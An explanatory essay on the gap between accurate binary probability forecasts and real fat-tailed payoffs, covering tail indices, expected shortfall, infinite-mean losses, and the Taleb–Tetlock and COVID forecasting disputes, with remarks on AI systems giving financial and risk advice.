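# Why accurate probabilities are not enough for AI systems advising on fat-tailed decisions

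## Forecasts, exposures and three kinds of advice

A probability forecast gives the chance that something will happen, such as rain tomorrow, a default on a loan or a fall in share prices. A decision also depends on what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose in each case. AI systems now answer questions about both, often in one reply, and a reply can be right about the chance and still leave its user exposed to serious loss. This danger is greatest for quantities such as market losses, epidemic deaths and electricity prices, where a handful of extreme cases make up much of the total.

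Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former trader who writes about extreme risks. His paper *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020) describes a manager who asks a trader whether the market will go up or down. The trader confidently answers "up". The manager then looks at the firm's positions and gets angry, because the trader is short, which means he makes money if the market falls. The trader sees no contradiction, because he thinks a rise is more likely but a fall, if it came, could be very large.

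Both can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose the trader sees three possible outcomes for the coming week and holds a short position of £100,000, so he gains £1,000 for each 1% the market falls and loses £1,000 for each 1% it rises.

| Market's move | Chance | Trader's result | Chance × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 1% | 70% | −£1,000 | −£700 |
| Down 1% | 25% | +£1,000 | +£250 |
| Down 20% | 5% | +£20,000 | +£1,000 |

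The last column adds up to an average gain of £550 a week, although the trader expects to lose money in seven weeks out of ten. If the crash were 5% instead of 20%, the trader would lose an average of £200 a week. The forecast "70% up" is correct in both cases, so the trader can't use it alone to decide which way to bet.

Taleb rightly calls the story mathematically trivial, but a real adviser would also have to ask whether the trader can last until a crash, because whether the bet suits him depends on that. With a 5% chance of a crash each week, he has a better than one-in-three chance of going twenty weeks without one, and he would lose about £9,500 on average over such a stretch.

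### The terms

An event is a set of outcomes that either occurs or does not, such as "more than 10 mm of rain falls tomorrow". Its probability is how likely it is to occur, on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.3 is the same as 30%). The probability that a quantity passes a stated level, as in the rain example, is a threshold probability. Taleb separates questions that have only two answers, such as who wins a presidential election, from open-ended quantities such as war deaths, medical bills or the depth of a market crash. A forecaster can turn any open-ended quantity into a yes/no event by picking a level, but this loses information about how far past that level the quantity goes.

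Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated at 30% if it rains on 30% of the days for which they announce a 30% chance. In a town where it rains three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone choose a day to hang out the washing. The Brier score distinguishes this forecaster from one who can tell wet days from dry ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, and lower is better. The "30% every morning" forecaster scores 0.49 on a wet day and 0.09 on a dry one, or 0.21 on average. A forecaster who said 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one would score 0.01. Neither calibration nor the Brier score depends on how hard it rained, because a shower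 and a flood both count as 1.

Exposure is how much a person or organisation gains or loses at each possible outcome. The same downpour can ruin a garden wedding and save a farmer the cost of irrigation. A payoff function expresses the exposure as a formula or a table, like the trader's results above. Under home insurance with a £500 excess, the householder and the insurer have different payoff functions for the same burst pipe. The householder pays the first £500 of any damage, and the insurer pays the rest.

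A distribution has a fat tail when extreme values are common enough to dominate totals and averages. If the richest person alive joined a thousand people in a hall, that person would own nearly all the wealth in the hall. Height does not have a fat tail, so adding the tallest person alive would barely change the group's total height. Usage varies a little, and Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, keeps "fat" for the most extreme distributions and calls milder ones "thick".

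The tail index, α, tells how fast the chance of larger values falls. Far out in the tail of many such distributions, the chance that a quantity X exceeds a level x is roughly

P(X > x) ≈ L × x^(−α),

where L is a constant, so doubling the level divides the chance by 2^α. The lower the index, the fatter the tail. Taleb matches the old observation that a fifth of Italians owned four-fifths of the land to an α of about 1.16. At that value, estates above 2,000 hectares would be about 45% as common as estates above 1,000. With an α of 3 they would be an eighth as common.

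Expected shortfall is the average loss in a stated share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For a commuter who logs 200 journeys, the worst 5% are ten journeys. If nine of them were delayed by 30 minutes and one by five hours, the expected shortfall is 57 minutes. An older measure, value at risk, gives only the point where the worst cases begin, which is 30 minutes in this example and would still be 30 minutes if the five-hour delay became a ten-hour one. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, a standard for how much capital banks must hold against their risk-weighted assets (RWA), defines expected shortfall as the average of all potential losses beyond the value at risk. A chapter of the same rules from the Bank for International Settlements requires banks that use their own models to compute it every day at the 97.5th percentile, which means averaging over the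 worst 2.5% of cases.

### When a probability and two costs are enough

Plenty of decisions need nothing about tails. Take a choice between acting and holding back, where acting is right if the event occurs. Let c_FP be the cost of acting needlessly (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of failing to act when the event does occur (a false negative), each measured against the better action in that situation. If the event has probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, because it is a mistake only when the event fails to happen. Holding back costs p × c_FN. Acting is at least as cheap when

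(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the cost threshold. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes et al., 2026) applies it to a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. Giving academic support to a student who doesn't need it costs 100, and not giving it to a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%. If the student has a 20% chance of dropping out, offering support costs 80 on average and not offering it costs 200. At a 5% chance, the averages are 95 and 50, so the college should not offer support.

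The right action can therefore go against the likelier outcome. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. In Elkan's figures, refusing an honest customer loses the bank 20 dollars and refusing a fraudster gains it 20; approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole sum, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. For a payment of 1,000 dollars, c_FP is then 40 (the 20 lost plus the 20 in forgone earnings) and c_FN is 1,020, so the threshold for refusing is just under 4%. For a payment of 50 dollars, it is 23%. At a 10% chance of fraud, the bank should approve the 50-dollar payment and refuse the 1,000-dollar one.

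Elkan also warns that all the costs must be measured from the same baseline. A German credit dataset that researchers had used for such work set the cost of refusing a good borrower at 1 and of refusing a bad one at 0, although the bank has the same cash either way.

Similar probabilities of disease can call for opposite actions, a point that *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Ledley and Lusted, writing in 1959. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) work out what this means for emergency triage. A service that counts a missed emergency as ten times worse than a needless referral should refer anyone with more than about a 1-in-11 chance of an emergency. If it counts a needless referral as ten times worse, the threshold rises to about 10 in 11. They hold that no ratio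 is correct for everyone, since a crowded city hospital and an anxious parent can reasonably want different ones.

So for a choice of this form, the adviser needs only an accurate probability and two known costs. If the user knows the costs, the probability is enough. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses an equivalent set-up, the cost-loss model, in which acting costs C, prevents a loss L and is worthwhile whenever p exceeds C/L. The true probability gives the lowest expense any forecast can achieve, whatever the ratio of C to L, so the forecaster need not know who will use it. Errors cost money only when they put the forecast on the wrong side of C/L. In one simulated setting with C/L at 0.2, two common ways of averaging forecasts led to an expense of 0.182, about a tenth above the minimum of 0.165.

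All of this assumes that each cost is a single number. When failing to act might cost £1,000 or £1 million, c_FN has to be an average over every size of loss. If the losses are fat-tailed, that average depends heavily on cases that almost nobody has seen.

### Three kinds of advice

In another example with invented figures, a bakery buys its electricity at the market price. There is a 5% chance of a price spike this winter. Nine in ten spikes would add £3,000 to the bakery's bills, and one in ten would add £23,000. A supplier offers a £400 contract that covers any such increase.

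An adviser could report only the probability, 5%. It would need to know little about the bakery except which event the owner cares about and by what date. That event depends on the business, since a price that would close a bakery may be only a minor problem for a supermarket. The owner then has to supply the stakes and do the arithmetic.

Or the adviser could give a payoff-weighted recommendation, naming the action with the best expected result given both probabilities and consequences. This requires the owner's payoff function, and a small omission from it can change the recommendation. The average spike costs £5,000, so the expected loss is 5% of that, £250, and the £400 contract looks like poor value. But suppose the owner has only £10,000 in the bank. A £23,000 bill would close the business, at a total cost to the owner of, say, £150,000. Including that raises the expected loss to £885,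 which makes the contract the better choice.

Regulators require human advisers to collect facts of this sort. The EU directive set out on the website of ESMA, the bloc's securities regulator, requires a firm giving investment advice to learn the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation, ability to bear losses, objectives and risk tolerance. The more detailed rules, in the UK text headed *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, add regular income, assets, financial commitments and the intended holding period. A firm without the required information "shall not recommend" anything, and using an automated system does not reduce its responsibility. Yamin and colleagues apply much the same standard to language models. When they remove the cost of needless support from the student's case, the correct response is to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

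Models may give little weight to important facts about a client even when they have them. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and fitted simple statistical models to the portfolios they recommended. For most of the models, self-reported risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight and income for very little, though GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used the profile more evenly. This pattern is worrying when extreme losses are possible, because a client who feels comfortable with risk may have no savings. Models do not give neutral advice when users leave out their details, either. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that default risk profiles differed by model family, with Llama cautious and GPT moderately aggressive, and that all of them shifted when the models were told the investor's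 age, wealth or experience.

The third kind of advice is about a tail hedge, which is a position, contract or precaution that limits loss in extreme cases, usually at a regular cost. The £400 contract and a back-up generator are both examples. The adviser must know the owner's breaking point, how the loss grows beyond it, what protection is already in place and how many winters of premiums the owner can afford. It must also check that the contract pays on the bakery's own price. If the contract pays on a wider index, that index and the bakery's price may move differently, which the Basel Committee calls basis risk.

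Hedging advice requires less precision about the probability. With £150,000 at stake, and the ordinary spikes as before, the contract is worth its price if the chance of a ruinous spike is above roughly 1 in 570, so the owner does not have to settle whether the true figure is 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. This is the main attraction of hedging advice, and also its weakness, because an adviser who never has to defend a probability can justify almost any premium by imagining a large enough disaster. Once the payoff function includes the closure of the business, the payoff-weighted recommendation and the hedging advice are both to buy the contract. They differ when the adviser does not trust its own estimate for the extreme case.

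Taleb firmly favors hedging, and holds that risk management means changing the payoff function rather than forecasting well. One of his examples shows that an adviser has to know that function precisely. In 2007, by his account, Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a "collapse" in property prices with a position that gained from a mild fall but lost heavily in a severe one. The bank was right about the crisis but lost 10 billion dollars on the hedge.

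## How the same probability can mean very different losses

Suppose two firms each have a 1% chance this year of a loss above £1 million. Losses of that size could still cost one firm £15,000 a year on average and the other £72,500, because the second firm's losses go much further past £1 million. A forecaster who estimates only the 1% chance will miss this difference. Taleb measures it in his paper on binary forecasts. The preprint has typographical errors, but readers can rederive its main results in a few lines.

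### The average loss beyond a threshold

Let X be the year's loss and K the threshold, here £1 million. Taleb compares two quantities. I₁ is the expected loss from the cases above K, so the full loss counts when X exceeds K and nothing counts otherwise. I₂ is K × P(X > K), which treats every such loss as if it stopped exactly at the threshold. Both contain the probability of passing K, which cancels when one is divided by the other:

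I₁ / I₂ = (mean of the losses above K) / K.

To find I₁, count each loss pound by pound. A loss above K always includes the first K pounds, and it includes each further pound only if it gets that far. Adding up the chances gives

I₁ = K × P(X > K) + ∫_K^∞ P(X > x) dx.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Probability Conflation*, a reply to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and his co-authors, that the second term can dominate the first when tails are heavy. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) call the second term the pure premium in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*. It is the average payout on a contract that covers everything above K, before the insurer adds its costs and profit.

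If losses follow a power law above K, the chance of passing a higher level x is P(X > K) × (K/x)^α. For α above 1, the integral comes to P(X > K) × K/(α − 1), and so

I₁ / I₂ = 1 + 1/(α − 1) = α/(α − 1).

Under a power law, the average loss beyond a threshold K is the same multiple of K however high K is. This is why Taleb holds that a fat-tailed quantity has no typical "disaster". He compares betting on a disaster to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness. Many distributions approach a power law only far out in the tail, so for them the multiple approaches a fixed value as K rises.

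With thin tails, the ratio of the average outcome beyond a threshold to the threshold itself shrinks towards 1 as the threshold rises. For a normal distribution, Taleb gets a ratio of 1.36 at the threshold that outcomes exceed 10% of the time and 1.06 at the threshold they exceed once in 10,000 times. Men taller than two metres, for example, are on average only a few centimetres taller than that.

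The two firms differ only in α, which is 3 for the first and 1.16 for the second. An α of 1.16 corresponds to the 80/20 pattern in land ownership.

| | α = 3 | α = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above £1 million | 1% | 1% |
| Threshold × chance | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Mean loss beyond the threshold | £1.5 million | £7.25 million |
| Expected yearly loss from such cases | £15,000 | £72,500 |
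| Chance of a loss above £5 million | 0.008% | 0.15% |
| Chance of a loss above £100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 21,000 |

Asking how likely each firm was to lose £5 million would have revealed the difference between them, since the second is about nineteen times as likely to lose that much. The difference is hard to learn from experience because nearly half of the second firm's expected yearly loss of £72,500 comes from losses above £100 million, and there is only about a 1-in-400 chance that fifty years of its accounts would include one.

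Taleb also uses the ratio to reinterpret a well-known finding in psychology, that people overestimate the chance of rare dangers such as floods and botulism. Someone who puts the second firm's chance at 7.25% has overstated it, but 7.25% of £1 million equals the expected loss. Some apparent overestimates of probability may therefore be sensible estimates of expected loss. This is a conjecture, because the paper has no data on what people had in mind when they answered. The corrected figure also isn't a probability, since at an α of 1.1 the multiplier is 11, which turns a 10% chance into 110%.

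### When more uncertainty lowers the chance and raises the payoff

The two firms have the same threshold probability but different tails. Taleb uses the lognormal distribution to show that the probability and the expected payoff can also move in opposite directions. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true of the product of many independent percentage changes. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, measures the uncertainty.

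To keep the mean fixed at m while σ varies, the logarithm must have a mean of ln m − σ²/2. (The preprint prints a different expression, from which its later formulas do not follow.) The level m then lies σ/2 standard deviations above the centre of the logarithm. Weighting each outcome by its size shifts that centre up by σ², which leaves m the same distance below it. With Φ for the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable,

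P(X > m) = 1 − Φ(σ/2) and I₁ = m × Φ(σ/2).

Take a start-up whose future value averages £1 million.

| σ | Median value | Chance of exceeding £1 million | Expected payoff from those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | £980,000 | 46% | £540,000 |
| 1 | £607,000 | 31% | £691,000 |
| 2 | £135,000 | 16% | £841,000 |
| 4 | £335 | 2.3% | £977,000 |

In the last row, the start-up is nearly always worthless, and almost all its value comes from a 1-in-44 chance of a payout averaging £43 million. Ignoring interest, the right to buy it later for £1 million would be worth about £80,000 in the first row and about £950,000 in the last. Ranking these rights by their chance of paying anything would put them in the reverse order of their value.

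Taleb goes further and says that a yes/no bet on a level far out in the tail and an open-ended contract starting at that level "almost always" react in opposite ways. That is too strong for the lognormal case. With the threshold at £10 million, the chance of passing it is 0.25% when σ is 1, 1.6% when σ is 2, and 0.5% when σ is 4. The probability peaks at σ = √(2 ln(K/m)), or about 2.1 here. Until σ reaches that value, more uncertainty raises both the probability and the expected payoff. An adviser who hears only that a rare outcome has become less likely therefore can't tell whether the user's exposure has grown or shrunk.

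The lognormal also shows that a ratio can be well above its limit even far into the tail. Its ratio of I₁ to I₂ tends to 1, so it is thin-tailed by Taleb's definition. But with σ at 2, the ratio is still 2.6 at the level that outcomes exceed 1% of the time, and 1.9 at the level they exceed 1 time in 10,000.

### What an error in the probability does to the loss

So far the forecaster has had the probability exactly right. Taleb and colleagues look at what happens when it is uncertain, and they start from the other end, by fixing the chance and asking for the loss. An engineer does this when designing a dyke for the flood that has a 1-in-100 chance of happening in a year. If P(X > K) = (L/K)^α, where L sets the scale, then the loss that goes with a probability p is

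K = L × p^(−1/α).

Halving p multiplies K by 2^(1/α). That is a factor of 1.26 when α is 3, but 1.8 when α is 1.16 and 3.2 when α is 0.6.

They then let p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Close to zero its density behaves like p^(a−1). The average of K^n depends on the average of p^(−n/α), which is finite only if a is greater than n/α. K therefore has a finite mean only if α > 1/a and a finite variance only if α > 2/a. (The paper lists two more conditions, with a + b in place of a, but these hold automatically.)

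If a forecaster's belief has a = 1 and b = 99, the average estimate is 1%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. K has infinite variance for any α up to 2, and an infinite mean for any α up to 1, even though that error looks modest.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that the error in the probability can be "small and controlled" while the error in the quantity is infinite, but the error in the probability is small only in absolute terms. For a rare event, the standard deviation of p is about 1/√a times its mean, so at an α of 1.16 the variance of K becomes infinite only when the typical error is at least three-quarters of the estimate. With a = 10 and b = 990, the estimate is again 1%, the standard deviation is 0.3 points, and the variance of K is finite. The variance becomes infinite because of the weight the forecaster gives to probabilities very close to zero. If the forecaster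 could rule out anything below 0.5% or above 2%, the highest possible K would be 3.3 times the lowest, which is a wide but manageable range. Relative errors of three-quarters are plausible for events that have hardly ever happened, so the result matters for pandemics and wars. It matters much less for a forecast based on hundreds of comparable cases.

### Infinite means and finite worlds

When α is 1, doubling the loss halves the chance of exceeding it. Losses between £1 million and £2 million then add as much to the mean as losses between £2 million and £4 million, or between £4 million and £8 million. This continues without end, so the mean is infinite. The mean is also infinite when α is below 1, because each range adds more than the one before it.

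The probability of passing a given threshold is still well defined when the expected loss is infinite. With an α of 0.7 and a 1% chance of losing more than £1 million, the chance of losing more than £5 million is 0.32%. But the expected loss cannot be used in calculations or comparisons, expected shortfall is infinite too, and any price for unlimited cover is too low on average. The average of past losses is still finite, but it tends to rise slowly and then jump whenever a new record loss arrives.

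Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect published estimates that fall in or near this range.

| Kind of loss | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Earthquake losses | 0.6–1.5 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Operational losses at banks, such as fraud and system failures | 0.7–1.2 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 |

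The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Of the eight business lines in the banking study, six had an α estimate below 1, but only two were significantly below it at the 95% level. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reports that infinite-mean models fit such data better overall, but acknowledges that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from one. Financial returns have lighter tails. According to Chen and Wang, their mean is typically finite and only their fourth or fifth moments are infinite. At an α of 4, the mean loss beyond a threshold is a third more than the threshold, so an accurate probability of exceeding the threshold is less misleading for someone who simply holds shares than for a cyber insurer.

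The obvious objection is that no loss can exceed all the money in the world, so every real mean is finite. Chen and Wang accept the premise and defend the models on the grounds that they fit, and that imposing a bound can give varying or even misleading results. How much the bound matters depends on α. If T is the largest possible loss and the power law simply stops there, the mean loss above K is

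[αK/(α − 1)] × [1 − (K/T)^(α−1)] / [1 − (K/T)^α].

Clark (2013), in *A Note on the Upper-Truncated Pareto Distribution*, works this out for a threshold of 1 million.

| α | T = 10 million | T = 100 million | T = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.8 million | 6.7 million | 13.9 million |
| 1.05 | 2.5 million | 4.4 million | 6.1 million |
| 1.95 | 1.8 million | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |

With a tail exponent of 1.95, an analyst can be far off about the largest possible loss and still get the mean about right. At 0.75, the mean is finite but depends heavily on the largest possible loss, which nobody has observed.

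Pandemics are the best-known case. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people, and estimated an α of about 0.62 for the largest. It took the world's population, 7.7 billion, as the upper bound on deaths. It then transformed the death tolls so that this bound became infinite, fitted a power law to the transformed figures and converted the result back. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this gave an estimated mean, or "shadow mean", of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million.

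The stretching formula is one of many possible choices. Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, held α at 0.617 and changed only the assumed shape of the tail near the bound. The mean death toll for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths was 25.7 million with Cirillo and Taleb's formula, 17.9 million with a sharp cut-off at the world's population, and 2.6 million with a tail that starts to fade at a hundredth of that population. Corral also found that the original formula concentrates probability close to the point where everyone dies, which he calls unphysical. He advises using other measures of risk instead of calculating the mean. That seems right for the mean number of deaths, since no epidemic on record is large enough to show which version of the tail is correct.

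Some bounds are much better known. Albrecher and Beirlant describe reinsurance contracts that pay only up to a stated limit, and catastrophe losses that can't exceed the value of the buildings in an area. In German flood losses from 1980 to 2013, the 15 largest yearly totals departed from the power-law line, and the fitted maximum was 0.28% of the building stock's value. Insurers may also make the tail thinner by inspecting the largest claims more closely.

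For an adviser, the most useful bound is often the one on the user's own loss. Suppose an insurer pays for everything above £5 million, or the owners of a limited company can lose no more than that. If there is a 1% chance that the loss exceeds £1 million, the expected yearly cost to the user is £14,800 at an α of 3, £24,200 at 1.16 and £30,700 at 0.7. Without the limit, the same three values of α give £15,000, £72,500 and infinity. The limit removes the part of the loss that depends most on α, so the adviser can be badly wrong about the tail and still give a usable figure.

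### How far the argument reaches

If the payoff is the same fixed sum however far X passes the threshold, I₁ and I₂ are equal and the problem disappears. Taleb's examples of such fixed payoffs include casino bets, referendums, whether a patient survives for a stated period, and whether a particular customer buys a particular item. He excludes the economic effects of an election and anything to do with epidemics.

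Even for open-ended losses, some of his conclusions go further than the mathematics supports. He writes that in risk management "one should never operate in probability space", but the formula for I₁ consists entirely of probabilities, one for each level. A single threshold probability is not enough to calculate the expected loss, but a correct distribution and a correct payoff function are, even with fat tails, as long as the expected loss is finite.

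Accurate probabilities for a few yes/no questions can be enough to price capped cover closely. Suppose the second firm wants to insure the slice of its losses between £1 million and £5 million. The exact pure premium is £14,200. A forecaster who supplies accurate probabilities for losses above £1, £2, £3, £4 and £5 million, and joins them with straight lines, gets £15,000. Taleb notes that exactly replicating an open-ended payoff would take an infinite series of yes/no bets, and the same example shows why. Cover with no upper limit would cost £62,500, and £48,300 of that is for the part of losses above £5 million, the highest threshold the forecaster covered.

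For a given α, the expected loss is proportional to P(X > K), so if the second firm's chance rises from 1% to 2%, its expected loss doubles to £145,000. Taleb and colleagues' claim that skill at predicting P(X > K) "provides no information" on the expected loss is therefore not quite right. But a forecaster can't get α from one probability. Two would be enough if the power law held exactly, because α would then be the logarithm of the ratio of the chances divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the levels. The result is sensitive to small errors, though. Rounding the second firm's chance of losing £5 million from 0.155% to 0.15% lowers the implied mean loss from about £7.3 million to £6.6 million.

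The payoff function can also make a mild tail dangerous. Taleb's example is XIV, a volatility-linked investment product that collapsed in February 2018. In his simplified version, each day's result is 1 − x², where x is the size of the market's move in standard deviations. A week with five moves of 1 and two of 0 earns 2, while a week with six moves of 0 and one of 5 loses 18. The average move is 0.71 in both weeks, so a forecast of an average below 1 would be correct both times. When losses grow with the square of the move, the ratio α/(α − 1) becomes α/(α − 2). This raises the ratio from 1.33 to 2 at an α of 4, and from 2 to infinity at an α of 2.

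### Estimating α from a few extreme cases

The adviser therefore needs to estimate α, and only the largest cases carry much information about it. The usual method, the Hill estimator, takes the k largest observations, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest of the k, and takes the reciprocal of that average. Under good conditions, its standard error is about α/√k.

With 25 extreme losses, the standard error is a fifth of the estimate. An α estimate of 1.16 then has a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.6, and the mean loss beyond £1 million could be anything from £2.6 million to infinity. Showing that an α of 1.16 is above 1 would take about 200 extreme losses. Chen and Wang suggest using the top 1–5% of the data, so a firm would need a record of 4,000 to 20,000 losses, which few have. Albrecher and Beirlant note that insurers facing rare events combine their own data with expert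 opinion and data on related risks, and sometimes have to set a price without a single data point.

The epidemic estimate has the same weakness. About 25 of the 72 epidemics exceeded 200,000 deaths, and Cirillo and Taleb estimated 1/α at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52. Two standard errors either way give an α between roughly 0.4 and 1.7, so their figures do not rule out a finite mean. They also changed each death toll at random by up to 20%, ten thousand times over, and 1/α stayed consistently above 1. This makes errors in the old chronicles less of a concern, but it can't make up for having so few large epidemics.

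The power law is open to doubt. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a lognormal to the same 72 epidemics. It described the full set well, and a power law did about equally well only among the 21 largest. The fitted α also kept rising as he raised the cut-off, as it would if the data were lognormal. A lognormal always has a finite mean, which Corral presents as an important difference, but here that is little reassurance in practice. His fitted σ of 3.58 implies an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average in the records. More than half of the implied average comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive.

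Overestimating α is also more dangerous than underestimating it. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) shows that an overestimate makes extreme losses look too rare, by a factor that grows without limit as the losses get larger. If the true α is 1.16 and the estimate is 1.5, the estimated chance of a loss 100 times the threshold is almost five times too low. An underestimate leads to excessive caution instead.

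Their remedy is to multiply the Hill estimate by 1 − θ, for some chosen θ between 0 and 1. The chance of still overestimating α then falls roughly as exp(−k × f(θ)), where f(θ) = −θ − ln(1 − θ). They prove that no other estimator that uses the same k observations and does not depend on the units of measurement can reduce this chance at a faster rate without more bias. With 200 extreme losses and θ at 0.2, the formula gives a chance of about 1%. With 25 it gives 56%, which is no protection. But the estimate also settles at 80% of the true α. For the second firm that is 0.93, so an adviser who used this remedy would report an infinite mean for losses that average £7.25 million.

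## The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Taleb made an early version of this argument with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist he later attacked. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) called yes/no bets "binaries" and open-ended exposures "vanilla". They warned that people facing a hard question about an open-ended exposure often answer an easier yes/no question instead, and that hedging such an exposure with yes/no bets "can be disastrous". An extract in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* gives the First World War as an example. A few observers saw that Europe's great powers might fight, but almost nobody foresaw a war that would kill twenty million people.

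The two men never finished the paper. Tetlock wrote on Twitter in 2020 that they had "almost converged" but split over whether society must put probabilities on extreme risks to set priorities. He also blamed Taleb's manner online. Tetlock had invited Taleb to help design forecasting exercises sensitive to such risks for a tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Taleb refused, arguing that skill at forecasting yes/no questions does not carry over to fat-tailed quantities.

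### What the tournaments measured

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored the forecasting tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, from 2011 to 2013. Five research programmes competed to give the most accurate probabilities on more than 200 questions about subjects such as the oil price, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. IARPA graded their forecasts by Brier score.

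Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best methods of combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. These methods beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The project randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions, so it could estimate where the gains came from. Training people to avoid common biases added about 10%, and so did having them work in teams or prediction markets. Better statistical methods of combining the forecasts added 35%. Each year the project moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters". Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average the following year, as it would have if they had mostly been lucky.

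*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) gave results for all four years and more than 400 questions. The project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the comparison groups, which included the control group, the rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

This is good evidence of skill at the questions IARPA asked. Its question writers chose events they thought were between 10% and 90% likely, because questions outside that range would not have separated good forecasters from bad ones. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of asking whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow, which nearly everyone would get right.

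We can therefore learn very little about rare events from the results. Suppose IARPA had asked 400 unrelated questions about events that each had a 1-in-1,000 chance. There is about a two-in-three chance that none of them would have happened, in which case a forecaster who said 1 in 1,000 every time would have scored slightly worse than one who said 1 in 10,000. The tournaments also tested forecasts of an event's size only when a question asked about it. Some asked about casualty numbers in naval clashes, but only at levels that the question writers thought reasonably likely.

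### The pandemic debate

Taleb and Tetlock were already quarrelling on Twitter in 2019. Their dispute moved into the *International Journal of Forecasting* during the COVID-19 pandemic, through a debate between Taleb and John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor of medicine. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and a colleague asked the two men to post their views on the same day in June 2020. Both thought that forecasting had failed, but Ioannidis wanted more reliable forecasts, while Taleb thought that single-number forecasts should not guide decisions about pandemics.

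*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) compared predictions with outcomes. New York expected to need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but 18,569 people were in hospital on 10 April, when the number of intensive-care patients there fell for the first time. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, and 896 people died. For swine flu in 2009, modellers predicted between 3,100 and 65,000 British deaths, and the total was 457.

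New York's empty beds are weak evidence against the model, because a forecast that frightens people into staying at home helps to make itself wrong. The swine-flu forecast is harder to excuse, because the total fell well below the whole predicted range. In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) noted that the columnist John Fund had faulted an epidemiologist's past forecasts by comparing their upper bounds with the actual deaths, although upper bounds are usually too high by design. He also noted that Ioannidis had predicted fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season, which was too low. Ioannidis and colleagues admitted the failure in a longer version of their paper.

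*A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (2022) found that about half of 22 models had a median bias below 10%. But 16 of the 22 failed a statistical test of their stated uncertainty, mostly because they were overconfident. Five of the six that passed were among the least informative.

*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) argues against forecasting such variables with a single number. It gives the example of a lognormal distribution in which 85% of outcomes fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it, much like the start-up with a σ of 2. If the quantity is a loss, someone who forecasts its mean will usually look too pessimistic. As a rule of thumb, the paper treats anything with an α of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice, because estimating its mean reliably takes too many observations.

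Ioannidis and colleagues called this a strawman because serious modellers use a full distribution for skewed quantities. Gelman agreed with Taleb about single-number forecasts but added that "distributional forecasts are really hard".

The two sides also argued about the 72 epidemics from which Cirillo and Taleb had estimated α. Ioannidis and colleagues said the dataset had an "astounding selection bias" because historical records preserve mainly the worst outbreaks. They wrote that thousands of outbreaks might have killed more than 1,000 people, and that the dataset includes none that started in sub-Saharan Africa before HIV. Taleb and his co-authors replied that a study of extremes has to select extreme events. They drew nine random samples of 30 epidemics each from the 72 and got similar values of α every time.

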